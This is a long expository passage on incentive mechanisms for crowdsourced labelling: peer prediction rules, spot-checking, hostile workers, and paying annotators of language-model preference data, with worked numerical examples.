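A requester who doesn't know how the workers differ has to learn it from their labels. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) recounts a proof by Goran Radanovic and Boi Faltings that, without this knowledge, no rule that collects only labels can make honesty strictly best for a mixed crowd. Learning a separate table for every pair of workers would take too much data, since 100 workers form 4,950 pairs. Agarwal and colleagues instead sort workers into groups that report alike and learn one table for each pair of groups, including each group paired with itself, so three groups need only six tables.

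The requester compares each of two workers with the same third worker and puts the two in one group if the comparisons give nearly the same table. In a course where students grade each other, one group might grade accurately, another might use only the top and bottom grades, and a third might reverse good and bad. An "A" from the second group could then earn a point when an accurate grader gives the same essay a "B".

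Grouping workers can leave a small gain from lying. Let ε₁ be the largest total difference, across all cells, between a pair's true table and the table for their groups, and let ε₂ be the error in estimating the group tables. Agarwal and colleagues proved that no strategy pays more than ε₁ + ε₂ above honesty, even if workers coordinate their reports to distort the groups. Workers who ignore the task still earn zero on average.

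In their example with four workers, two pairs of like-minded workers agree 30 percentage points more often than chance. Workers from different pairs agree less often than chance, by 30 points in two cases and 10 in the other two. The group table averages these to 20 points, which makes ε₁ equal to 0.2. Honest workers score 0.23, so the proof only just guarantees that workers earn more by looking at the tasks. The bound is pessimistic here, because the group tables match the right labels for every pair and honesty is the best-paid strategy.

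More data reduces ε₂ but not ε₁, which depends on how well the crowd divides into groups. In eight collections of real crowd labels, with between 10 and 766 workers, Agarwal and colleagues found that a few groups were enough to keep ε₁ small. They did not measure ε₂, because the workers had too few tasks in common. Getting enough shared tasks may be the harder problem in practice, because the number the proof requires grows with the square of the number of labels and the inverse square of the precision. With four labels and a precision of 0.1, each worker would need about 1,600 tasks, ignoring constant factors.

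### Questions of different kinds

Differences between tasks cause problems even when the workers are identical. Suppose a requester asks three questions about each restaurant: whether it is noisy, whether it takes cards and whether it has a toilet. Honest workers say "yes" to the noise question half the time and agree with each other on it 68% of the time. On each of the other two questions, they say "yes" 90% of the time and agree 92% of the time. If the requester scores the noise question and estimates chance agreement from the other two, the estimate is 0.82, and honest workers score 0.68 − 0.82 = −0.14.

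*Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (Mandal, Leifer and colleagues, 2016) shows that giving each question its own table of matches does not guarantee that honesty pays best. In its example with three tasks, honest workers score −0.02, −0.19 and −0.02, while a worker who always gives the same answer scores 0.11, 0.22 and 0.11. Under the paper's revised rule, a pair of labels earns a point if it is more common on the shared question than it would be on the other questions used for the deduction. The paper proves that honesty is then the best-paid strategy and pays strictly more than ignoring the tasks, provided that workers are interchangeable and no pair of labels is equally common in both places.

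The proof also assumes that a worker uses the same strategy on every question. Shuffling justifies this assumption when all tasks look alike, but here workers can read the question. In the restaurant example, the repaired rule counts any pair of answers about noise as a match unless both are "yes". On the other questions, it counts only identical answers as a match. Honest workers average 0.44, while a worker who never visits the restaurant and answers "no" on noise and "yes" on the rest averages 0.70 against honest peers. Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium when workers can adjust their strategy to the question. Mandal and colleagues leave this case for later work.

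### The determinant rule

*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) gives a payment rule that doesn't require learning a table of matches. Honesty is a dominant strategy under this rule, meaning that no other strategy pays a worker more, whatever the other workers do. If each question has C possible answers, 2C questions are enough, or four for yes-or-no questions.

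The requester splits the questions into two sets of at least C each. For each set and each pair of workers, the requester counts how often every combination of answers occurs and puts the counts in a square table, M₁ for one set and M₂ for the other. The payment is

worker i's payment = sum over all peers j of det(M₁) × det(M₂)

where det is the determinant. For a yes-or-no question it is (both "yes") × (both "no") − (only i "yes") × (only j "yes"). Kong illustrates the rule with two workers who usually disagree on 11 questions. The following counts give the same determinants as Kong's example.

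| | Both "yes" | Only i "yes" | Only j "yes" | Both "no" | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six questions | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −6 |
| Last five questions | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −4 |

The peer adds −6 × −4 = 24 to worker i's payment. Both determinants are negative because the two workers disagree, but their product is positive, so a worker whose honest opinions differ from a peer's gains nothing by imitating the peer.

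Honesty is a dominant strategy because determinants multiply. On average, each determinant is proportional to the determinant of the workers' true joint probabilities. If a worker distorts some answers, this average is multiplied by the determinant of the distortion matrix, which is between −1 and 1. The payment uses two sets of questions, so the worker's average pay is multiplied by the square of this factor. A worker who reverses a random 10% of yes-or-no answers has a factor of 0.8 and keeps 64% of the average pay. Guessing at random or always giving the same answer has a factor of 0 and earns nothing on average. Reversing every answer has a factor of −1 and leaves pay unchanged, so the requester still has to work out whether the labels are reversed.

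The rule also pays nothing on average to a worker who merges similar labels, such as by calling every monkey an ape, because merging two labels makes the determinant zero, whereas correlated agreement pays that worker as much as an honest one. But the strict and lenient graders also earn nothing from each other under this rule, however carefully they read. The lenient grader never says "weak", so one row of their table is always empty and the determinant is zero. They would be paid if workers were grouped.

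Pay is also noisy when there are few questions. Suppose two honest workers, each with accuracy 0.8, answer four yes-or-no questions with balanced labels. The payment is 0 with probability 0.92, 1 with probability 0.056 and −1 with probability 0.024, so it averages 0.032. If effort costs two cents per question, the bonus level has to be about $2.47 for the average payment to cover it.

Kong's proof assumes that workers don't communicate and that each applies one strategy to all questions. If both workers answer according to a visible cue that splits the questions in half, they earn nearly eight times the honest average under Kong's rule in this example, and less than three times under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule. Honesty is also a dominant strategy only for people who already know their answer, such as diners reviewing a restaurant. If nobody else makes an effort, comparing a careful worker's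 answers with theirs can't reward the care.

*Information Elicitation Meets Clustering* (2021) uses determinants to combine workers' labels. Its method sorts the tasks into the same groups whatever strategies the workers use, but the requester needs outside information to tell which group is "yes".

### Correcting a noisy reference answer

Surrogate scoring rules take another route to a dominant strategy. They score each worker against a reference answer, such as a peer's label, and adjust the points so that the errors in the reference cancel out on average. Suppose the reference misses 40% of offensive images and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The requester wants to pay one point for a correct label and nothing for a wrong one, and can do so on average with these points:

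| | Reference is "offensive" | Reference is "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Worker reports "offensive" | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Worker reports "harmless" | −0.8 | 1.2 |

If the image is offensive, a worker who labels it offensive expects 0.6 × 1.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 1 point, and a worker who labels it harmless expects 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. For a harmless image, the correct label likewise earns 1 point on average and the wrong one 0. If offensive images are rare, paying for correct labels would still push an unsure worker towards "harmless", so the full method asks workers for probabilities and applies the same correction to a strictly proper scoring rule.

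Workers can differ in skill by any amount, because the correction depends only on the errors of the reference. But a correct answer must exist, the worker's errors must be independent of the reference's, and the requester must know or estimate the reference's error rates. Liu and Chen built a dominantly truthful rule from the same idea, which comes from machine learning with noisy labels. According to Kong, their rule needs many tasks and some prior knowledge. The rewards and penalties also grow as the reference gets worse. If the reference is right only 55% of the time on both kinds of image, a match must earn 5.5 points and a mismatch must lose 4.5.

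### Experts in a crowd of non-experts

Skilled workers may expect other workers to make a predictable mistake. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but most people guess Florida, so an expert paid for matching a peer has an incentive to answer Florida.

Their essay example shows that the same problem arises with effort. Half the essays have good content, half have good writing and half are long. Graders judge content correctly 70% of the time, writing 90% of the time and length always. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, two workers who both report on content score 0.08, two who report on writing score 0.32 and two who report on length score 0.50, so graders earn more if they ignore the content and report on length.

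Kong and Schoenebeck propose asking workers for their own answers and for the answers that less careful workers would give. The requester then pays for the information that content grades share beyond what writing and length explain. This assumes that skilled workers know what unskilled workers believe, which seems reasonable for Florida and Maine. The requester must also know which kinds of information are more valuable, or have enough tasks to learn this.

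Experts may also have more detailed information than the requester's labels let them report. *Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds* (Han, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) considers a crowd in which some forecasters have a precise reading of tomorrow's weather and other people know only that sun is likely. Each worker chooses which kind of report to give. The paper proposes two payment rules. One puts payments for the different kinds of report on a common scale, and the other pays for the information that a report shares with a peer's. Honesty is an equilibrium under both, and a false report pays the same as the honest one only if it implies the same probability of sun. The requester and workers must know in advance how each group's information relates to the weather. The model includes no hostile workers, so it doesn't show what share of them the rules can tolerate.

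### Hostile workers

A hostile worker wants to spoil the data and doesn't respond to pay. *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang, 2021) models a crowd in which a share α of workers are hostile. These workers see their signals, agree on a plan and submit whatever they like, while the other workers try to maximise their own pay.

The simplest rule pairs each worker with a random peer and measures how far the pair's joint answers are from what chance would produce. With many workers and tasks, no strategy pays more than about 4α above honesty, and more data doesn't reduce that 4α. If workers have accuracies of 0.8 and labels are balanced, honesty pays 0.18, so honest effort is guaranteed to pay more than ignoring the tasks while α is below about 4.5%.

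Schoenebeck and colleagues remove this remaining error with an algorithm that learns from partly corrupted data. It compares each worker with every peer on a separate batch of tasks. A hostile peer can corrupt all of its own batch but no others, so corrupted batches are easier to detect when batches are larger. The gain from lying shrinks towards zero as workers and tasks increase. However, the proof requires α to be below 1/900, or at most 11 hostile workers in a crowd of 10,000. A second version, which scores workers against labels inferred with the Dawid–Skene model, tolerates at most a third of that share, or three workers in 10,000, and fewer if the labels are hard to tell apart.

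These limits come from the proof's learning algorithm, and a better algorithm would raise them, so the rules may well tolerate more in practice. Both versions that remove the error also assume that the other workers are alike in what they see, so they don't protect a requester whose honest workers make different kinds of errors. Such an algorithm might treat those workers as saboteurs.

A requester who can check a few items can cope with far more hostility from workers. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) assumes that only an unknown fraction of workers, possibly a minority, is reliable and that the rest can do anything. The requester can still pick out almost all the good items, and the number of ratings needed from each worker doesn't grow with the number of items. However, the result assumes that the reliable workers make an effort and doesn't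 cover how to pay them for it.

### Labellers with a stake in the result

Some labellers care about the result without being hostile. A person labelling political posts, for example, may want the finished filter to favour one side. Peer prediction payments can outweigh a small interest of this kind. With balanced labels, accuracies of 0.8 and a bonus level of 11 cents, a worker who reverses an answer under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule loses about four cents on average. A worker who values the reversed label at more than that will still reverse the answer.

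Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labellers who care only about how the trained system behaves. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a system, often a language model, on people's choices between pairs of outputs. Labellers differ in what they want the system to do, and the requester wants the system that satisfies them most on average. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can get a system they like better by misreporting their preferences.

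They proved that two existing methods are not strategyproof, and that under one of them a single labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. The labeller gains influence over the rest of the system's behaviour by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. With k labellers, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, or 10% with ten labellers. The proof treats the problem as an election. By a classic theorem, a strategyproof voting rule either follows one fixed voter or always chooses between the same two options, and either kind of rule can give the voters a poor result.

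Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an alternative without payments. It estimates each labeller's preferences separately, as a weight on each feature of the output, and takes the median weight for each feature. Suppose five labellers want weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 on a feature. If the last one claims to want 5, the average jumps from 0.5 to 1.32, but the median stays at 0.5. The method is only approximately strategyproof because it estimates the weights from a limited number of choices. The possible gain from lying shrinks as the square root of the number of comparisons per labeller grows.

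The median works only if the system can adjust each feature independently of the others. If making answers shorter also makes them less polite, a labeller may gain by misreporting a preference about length to influence politeness. More labellers bring the median closer to what the population wants, but they also add estimation error, so the number of comparisons per labeller must grow faster than the square of the number of labellers.

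## Checking a small share of the answers

Most of the payment rules so far are designed to work without the true answers. But the requester can often pay to learn the true answers for a few tasks, for example by having a doctor label some of the scans or a teaching assistant mark some of the essays. If the requester picks these tasks at random after the workers have answered, workers have to treat every task as one that might be checked.

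Suppose effort costs a worker two cents per task and raises accuracy from 0.5 to 0.9. The requester pays $1 for each checked answer that turns out to be correct and nothing for one that is wrong. If it checks a share s of the answers, effort raises the worker's average pay by s × 0.4 dollars per task, which covers the two cents when

s ≥ 0.02 / 0.4 = 0.05

Checking one answer in twenty is therefore enough. The calculation doesn't depend on the other workers' answers, so a worker does better by making an effort even if everybody else says "yes" to every question. No rule based only on workers' reports can guarantee that.

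Careful workers in this example earn 4.5 cents per label on average, compared with about 5.1 cents under output agreement. The requester also pays for the checks. If an expert charges $1 per task and five workers label each task, the requester can check five labels against each expert answer, so the checks add one cent per label, averaged over all labels.

Offering $10 instead of $1 for a correct checked answer reduces the necessary share to 0.5% and leaves average pay unchanged. But a worker who labels 20 tasks then has a 90% chance of never being checked, up from 36%. Workers who dislike risk, or who doubt that the checks exist, may guess. An expert who makes mistakes raises the necessary share. With the $1 payment and an expert who is right only 90% of the time, the requester has to check 6.25% of the answers.

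### Adding peer comparison to the checks

This simple scheme pays the same for every unchecked answer. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that comparing those answers with other workers' answers can force the requester to check more, even though it looks like an easy improvement.

They proved that when workers share cues that take no effort to observe, such as the length of an essay, no payment rule that uses only workers' reports and needs no prior knowledge of how signals are distributed can guarantee that honest effort is the best-paid equilibrium. Suppose workers could honestly report either of two kinds of signal, A or B, in equilibrium, and the rule pays at least as much for A as for B. Because the rule uses only the reports, it pays the same amounts whichever signal the requester wants. If the requester wants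 B, which takes effort to observe, and A takes none, workers do better by all reporting A, since they earn at least as much and avoid the effort.

Checks can break this tie, because only the signal the requester wants helps a worker agree with the expert. How many checks this takes depends on what the unchecked answers earn. Suppose the requester in the example above adds output agreement, paying 6.25 cents for each match on an unchecked answer. Careful workers match 82% of the time. Workers who all report the same free cue match every time, but if the cue is unrelated to the truth they are right on only half of the checked answers. Honest effort pays a crowd more than the cue when

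0.4 × s ≥ 0.02 + 0.18 × 0.0625 × (1 − s)

The left side is what careful workers gain on checked answers, and the right side is their effort plus the matching bonuses they miss on unchecked ones. The share s now has to be at least 7.6% instead of 5%. To make a single worker abandon the cue while everyone else kept using it, the requester would have to check 11.9% of the answers, since this worker would match the others only half the time. Raising the matching bonus increases the share that must be checked. At 20 cents per match, honest effort pays better only when the requester checks 12.8% of the answers.

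Gao and colleagues proved the general version for any peer rule under which reporting the cue is an equilibrium that pays more than honesty when no answers are checked and effort is no burden to workers. They showed that these rules include output agreement, the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, correlated agreement and several rules in which workers make predictions, provided the cue takes each value equally often.

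The result depends heavily on the requester's goals. Gao and colleagues assume that the reward for a correct checked answer is fixed and that the requester doesn't care about the total payout. That suits a teacher giving grades or a website giving badges, but not a company paying cash. They also assume that the checks are random, whatever the workers report, and they count the combined scheme as a success only when honest effort is the best-paid equilibrium. In the example, honest effort is already an equilibrium at 6.25 cents per match with no checks, so a requester who is confident that workers won't settle on a shared cue could save the expert's fee.

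In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reply that the theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion. If workers would earn more by reporting an effortless cue than by answering honestly, even if effort were no burden to them, then the peer comparison cannot help motivate them. They also object to the fixed reward, since a requester can make the necessary share of checks as small as it likes by raising the reward. Instead of paying for each task separately, they prefer a tournament, which ranks workers by score and pays them by rank.

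The spot check equivalence of a peer rule is the share of tasks a requester would have to check, using checks alone, to get the same effort for the same money. This puts peer rules and checking on the same scale. In one simulation, 50 workers labeled 500 tasks with four possible labels, five workers per task, and each worker earned a payment for every other worker they outscored. The error rates came from labels that people gave on Mechanical Turk. When the goal was to keep workers at 60% of full effort, output agreement and the peer truth serum did better than checking 60% of the tasks, and correlated agreement did slightly worse than checking half. Correlated agreement improved as workers did more tasks, while Kong's determinant rule performed poorly because its scores were so noisy. All the peer rules were weak when the crowd made little effort, because careless workers' answers are a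 poor standard for judging other workers.

These figures don't settle the dispute, because the simulated workers always report what they see, and those who make no effort guess independently, with no shared cue to use. A tournament removes part of the temptation to use a cue, since the total payment is fixed and a crowd that switches to one earns no extra money, but the crowd still saves effort. Xu and colleagues accept that easy cues remain a serious problem in practice. People who judge a language model's answers, for example, can tell whether an answer sounds authoritative much more easily than whether it is true.

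### Deciding which answers to check

The requester can also use the reports to decide which answers to check, an idea Gao and colleagues left for future work. In *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019) let the chance of a check depend on the grade a student reports and on the grades other students gave the same work. Students whom the teaching assistant doesn't check earn nothing. The assistant can check everyone who graded a piece of work by marking it once, so the workload depends on the grade most likely to be checked, not on the sum of the chances over all the grades. Dong and colleagues use a learned policy to decide whether to buy a check.

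A related result shows how few checks are enough when people report their own ability. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, consider a home exam in which students report their own scores and the teacher can retest some of them. The teacher sets a cutoff, say 0.6. Anyone who reports 0.6 or less gets 0.6 without a retest. Anyone who reports more gets the reported score, but faces a retest with probability

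(report − cutoff) / report

and gets zero if the report was false. A student who falsely reports 0.9 faces a retest a third of the time and so averages 0.6, which is available without lying. The same is true of every other false report above the cutoff, so nobody gains by exaggerating. The disadvantage is that students below the cutoff get more than they deserve. Meir and colleagues proved that, if honest students must never lose out and no grade can be negative, no truthful rule can retest fewer people without giving away more unearned marks. With the actual distribution of SAT scores, an American college admissions test, retesting 20% of students keeps the average excess below 5% of the grade.

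A requester could use the same idea to pay workers according to the accuracy they claim, and check those who claim the most. But the proof assumes that a retest reveals the true score exactly, and a short test of a worker doesn't. Someone with an accuracy of 0.8 gets exactly eight out of ten questions right only 30% of the time. For noisy tests, Meir and colleagues give truthful rules, but these need negative grades, which means a paid worker could owe money. They suspect that without negative grades, no such rule does better than a mixture of testing everyone and testing nobody. The model also treats ability as fixed, so it doesn't cover workers who know how to do the job and choose not to.

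### Checking answers that have no true label

Annotators who choose the better of two answers to help train a language model can reasonably disagree, so a mismatch with an expert's choice is weak evidence of how much effort an annotator made.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many answers need checking. In its model, an annotator judges a share η of the answer pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest. A careful annotator chooses as a random member of the public would. If 90% of people prefer one of the answers, a careful annotator and a careful expert agree 82% of the time. If only 60% prefer it, they agree 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from an annotator who picks at random. Telling a careful annotator from a random one, with a 10% chance of error either way, takes about a dozen checks when 90% of people prefer one answer and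 about 4,000 when 60% do.

Real collections of preference labels fall between these extremes. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated the split of opinion on each pair in four collections, mostly with models trained to predict people's choices. In three of them, even a checker who knew the split exactly would need 100 to 500 checks per annotator to reach a reasonable error rate. In the fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner, far fewer were enough. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, the company would have to check a few hundred every week, and might as well have the experts do the labelling.

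They propose self-consistency monitoring, in which the annotator unknowingly labels some pairs twice and the company counts how often the two labels match. The annotator only has to agree with themselves, so the public's opinion no longer matters. If careful annotators change their minds 1% of the time, they match themselves on 99% of repeated pairs, while someone who labels at random matches on 50%. In calculations based on the four collections, this method generally beat expert checks, and its advantage was largest where opinion was most evenly split. The company pays for the repeated labels but doesn't need to pay an expert.

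The model's weakness is its assumption that careless answers are random. An annotator who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent without judging quality. Always picking the first answer is just as consistent, unless the company swaps the order when it repeats a pair. Checking for self-consistency can therefore catch random clicking but can miss annotators who follow a simple rule instead of judging. The paper includes no trial with paid annotators that would show which is more common.

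Gold questions, tasks with known answers mixed in among the others, can catch some lazy rules. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, conclude that gold questions for preference labels need answers that almost everybody agrees on, and must look like ordinary questions so that annotators can't save their effort for them. To find suitable pairs of answers, they use a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and keep the pairs on which it is most certain. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model agreed with the recorded labels for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most certain.

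They then hired 90 people through the research platform Prolific to choose the safer of two answers in nine pairs. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For half the annotators, the gold questions looked like all the others. For the rest, the same two pairs included an instruction to choose a particular answer. The researchers compared the two groups' accuracy on the other seven pairs.

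| Type of gold question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary question | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Includes an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Ordinary-looking gold questions separated good annotators from worse ones more clearly, by 11 percentage points compared with 7. With 45 people in each half, that four-point difference could easily be chance. Everybody was offered the same bonus, so the trial can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so an annotator could do well on all nine while skimming the close calls that make up much of a real job.

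Both papers also study how to base pay on n checks when annotators dislike risk. They measure the company's shortfall from what it could achieve if it saw effort directly. When pay rises in proportion to the number of checks passed, the shortfall shrinks like 1/n, and Liu, Wang and colleagues proved that no contract can shrink it at a faster rate. When the company pays a single bonus for reaching a pass mark, the shortfall shrinks only like 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to about a quarter under proportional pay and to about 44% under the single bonus.

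With more checks, a careful annotator would almost never fail a pass mark by bad luck. But annotators respond to the more precise test by easing off until they are only just above the mark, where some still fail, and the company has to compensate them for that risk. Liu, Cai and colleagues nevertheless see an advantage in the pass mark, because it gives the company clearer control over how much effort annotators make. For annotators who care only about average pay, proportional pay reaches the ideal with any number of checks. In all these cases the company sets the contract once, before the work starts, so it needs to know in advance how burdensome annotators find the effort.

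## Proofs about learning the right price over many rounds

A requester who doesn't know workers' effort costs can try different bonuses over many rounds and learn from the results. Liu and Chen designed one method for this in 2016 and another in 2017, neither of which uses correct answers. Both assume that a worker's effort cost is drawn at random for each task from the same distribution. The best bonus depends on that distribution, which the requester doesn't know.

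Suppose three workers label each task, a correct majority answer is worth $1 to the requester, and the requester pays by output agreement. Workers are right 90% of the time with effort and 60% without. If effort costs are spread evenly between zero and two cents, the best bonus is about 8.3 cents per match. Everyone then makes an effort, the majority is right 97% of the time, and the requester keeps about 77 cents per task after paying the bonuses. Without a bonus it would keep 65 cents. If effort costs instead range from zero to four cents, the requester has to pay 41 cents per task to get everyone to make an effort, which leaves it 56 cents, and the best bonus is zero.

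### The cut-off for making an effort

To choose a bonus, the requester has to predict how workers will respond to it. P_H is a worker's accuracy with effort, P_L is their accuracy without it, B is the bonus, and F(c) is the share of tasks on which effort costs a worker c or less. Because other workers' answers don't depend on this worker's cost, effort that is worthwhile at one cent is also worthwhile at half a cent. Every worker therefore has a cut-off and makes an effort only on tasks where it costs less than that.

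Suppose all the others use the cut-off c*. Their average accuracy is then

p̄ = P_L + (P_H − P_L) × F(c*)

A worker with accuracy p matches one of them with probability p × p̄ + (1 − p) × (1 − p̄). Effort raises p from P_L to P_H, which raises the chance of a match by (P_H − P_L) × (2p̄ − 1). The worker gains B times that amount, so in an equilibrium where everyone has the same cut-off,

c* = B × (P_H − P_L) × (2p̄ − 1)

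The cut-off appears on both sides, because p̄ depends on it. When other workers try harder, their answers become a better guide to the truth, and trying hard pays better. Effort therefore rises slowly at first and then quickly. For the example with costs up to two cents:

| Bonus (cents) | Cut-off (cents) | Tasks done with effort | Workers' average accuracy | Requester keeps per task (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
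| 0 | 0 | 0% | 60% | 65 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 19% | 66% | 66 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 39% | 72% | 70 |
| 8 | 1.71 | 86% | 86% | 76 |
| 8.33 | 2 | 100% | 90% | 77 |

A requester who tried only bonuses of up to four cents would see almost no benefit and might conclude that bonuses are a waste of money.

Liu and Chen proved that exactly one positive cut-off exists if workers who make no effort still do better than a coin toss and if higher costs are never more common than lower ones. If workers who make no effort only guess, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody tries. In the example, effort then jumps instead of rising gradually, so that nobody makes an effort below a bonus of 6.25 cents and everybody may above it.

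The 2017 mechanism pays by the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The same equation holds if half the true answers are "yes". If the share is h, the right-hand side is multiplied by 4h(1 − h), provided each answer counts equally towards agreement and towards the chance estimate, so rare labels again require a higher bonus level. (The appendix to the 2017 paper prints a different constant term, which doesn't follow from the steps before it.)

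Under both rules, a crowd that reverses every answer has the same cut-off and earns the same pay as an honest one. Liu and Chen suggest a remedy for a requester who knows which answer is more common. The requester occasionally compares a worker's answer with the toss of a coin weighted towards the more common answer. Honest workers match the coin more often than workers who reverse their answers, but workers who always give the more common answer match it even more often.

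### Asking workers what effort costs them

In the 2016 mechanism, workers report their effort cost for each task. The requester knows the highest possible cost and both accuracy levels, but not how the costs are distributed. A learning round has four steps.

1. Workers report their costs. The requester assigns the highest possible cost to anyone who declines.
2. The requester draws a cut-off at random between zero and the highest possible cost.
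3. Workers who reported a cost above the cut-off get the bonus with the probability that a worker who made no effort would match a peer. Their answers don't affect this, so they have no reason to try.
4. The other workers are paid by output agreement. The requester sets their bonus with the cut-off equation, using earlier cost reports to estimate F(c*), and adds a small margin to cover errors in the estimate.

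The requester leaves out a worker's own reports when setting that worker's bonus, so nobody can raise their own bonus by exaggerating their costs. Exaggerating can also shut a worker out of a profitable round. Suppose effort costs a worker half a cent, the highest possible cost is two cents, and the worker reports one cent. In a quarter of the rounds, the random cut-off falls between the true and the reported cost, and the worker misses an average profit of a quarter of a cent. The average loss is therefore about 0.06 cents per task. In general, exaggerating by s loses the worker an average of s² / (2c_max) per task, where c_max is the highest possible cost.

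A worker can still benefit indirectly from an exaggerated report, because it can raise other workers' bonuses, making them more careful and easier to match. But because of the margin in step 4, workers below the cut-off almost always have enough reason to make an effort already.

The mechanism does less to deter workers from understating their costs. A worker who does so can be admitted when the cut-off is below their true cost, and the bonus then doesn't cover their effort. Liu and Chen's proof counts this as a loss but assumes the worker makes the effort anyway. A worker who guesses instead expects the same pay as one the requester turned away. Their theorem states only that an approximate equilibrium exists in which reports get steadily closer to the true costs, and it doesn't rule out other equilibria in which workers understate them.

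Over a long project, the requester must split its rounds between learning the costs and using what it has learned. The 2016 mechanism chooses between the two at random and makes learning rounds rarer over time. In a project of a million rounds, it would use about the first 2,600 entirely for learning, and about 14% of the rounds near the end. In the other rounds, it sets the bonus that looks best so far and compares each worker with the majority of the others, which is cheaper than comparing them with one peer.

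Such a method is usually measured by its regret, the total utility the requester loses compared with paying the best fixed bonus from the start. If the requester spends about T^z of its T rounds on learning, it loses at most an amount proportional to T^z in those rounds, apart from a logarithmic factor. The errors in its estimates shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of learning rounds, and the resulting losses add up to about T^(1−z/2). The two losses grow at the same rate when z = 2/3, which gives a regret of order T^(2/3) log T. Ignoring the logarithm and the constants, the regret over a million rounds is 10,000, or an average of 0.01 per round, if a correct label is worth 1.

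This guarantee assumes that workers don't collude. The mechanism pays by output agreement, so workers could still all answer "yes", and Liu and Chen acknowledge that their results don't remove this problem. They thought the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule could probably solve it for a single round, but conjectured that ruling out collusion is much harder when the same workers keep returning.

### Learning accuracy from agreement

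In Liu and Chen's 2017 mechanism, workers report only labels, not their costs. Without the costs, the requester can't calculate in advance how workers will respond to a bonus, so it has to try the bonus and measure their accuracy. It has no correct answers to compare the labels with, but it can see how often two workers agree.

If both workers have accuracy p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

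agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)²

Since p is above one half, the requester can take the positive square root:

p = 1/2 + √(2 × agreement − 1) / 2

If two workers agree on 68% of tasks, then 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36, the square root is 0.6, and their accuracy is 0.8. An accuracy of 0.2 would produce the same agreement rate.

The estimate is much less precise for poor workers. Workers with an accuracy of 0.8 agree 68% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the typical error in the measured agreement rate is about 0.05, which causes an error of about 0.04 in their estimated accuracy. Workers with an accuracy of 0.55 agree 50.5% of the time, and an error of 0.05 in that rate moves their estimated accuracy up to 0.67 or down to 0.5. Measuring their accuracy as precisely as that of the better workers would take about 40 times as many comparisons.

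The formula also fails if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose all workers get the same half of the tasks right and guess on the rest. Their true accuracy is 0.75 and they agree on 75% of tasks, but the formula gives 0.85. If workers answer "yes" to everything, they always agree, and the formula gives an accuracy of 1. The learning step uses plain agreement, without the Dasgupta–Ghosh deduction for chance, so the requester would conclude that its current bonus produces perfect labels.

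### Bonus levels as slot machines

The requester can now judge each bonus it tries. Choosing which to try next is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler must spend some money finding the best machine and wants to spend the rest on that machine. Each possible bonus is a machine, or "arm".

There are infinitely many possible bonuses, so Liu and Chen divide the range into about T^(1/4) equal steps, where T is the number of rounds. For a project of 10,000 rounds and a maximum bonus of ten cents, this gives ten arms, from one cent to ten. In round t, the requester checks whether it has tried any arm fewer than √t × ln t times. If so, it tries that arm with a few randomly chosen workers, gives each pair a shared task and some separate ones, and records whether they agree on the shared task. Otherwise, it offers the whole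 crowd the bonus that looks best so far.

This takes a lot of testing. Over 10,000 rounds, the requester must test each of the ten arms about 920 times, so more than nine rounds in ten are tests. With a million rounds and 32 arms, tests still take up about 44% of the rounds. Each test uses only four workers, but a requester with a short project would have few rounds left to use what it had learned.

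### Two groups that set each other's pay

Liu and Chen split the crowd at random into two groups so that workers can't earn a higher bonus later by doing careless work now. The requester sets each group's bonus using only the other group's labels, but scores each worker against a peer from the same group. A careless worker can therefore change the bonus only for the other group. The peers who score that worker keep the same bonus, so their effort doesn't change. The schedule of tests is also fixed in advance, regardless of anyone's answers. Since carelessness today can't improve a worker's future pay, the best strategy is to treat each round as if it were the only one and use the cut-off for the bonus on offer.

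This argument covers one worker acting alone while the others follow the equilibrium. It also requires workers to believe that the requester keeps the two groups' data apart.

### Why the regret grows like T^(3/4)

The proof adds up three losses. Suppose the requester has T^z arms and tries each about T^θ times, leaving out logarithms.

- Testing takes T^(θ+z) rounds, and each can cost the requester up to a fixed amount.
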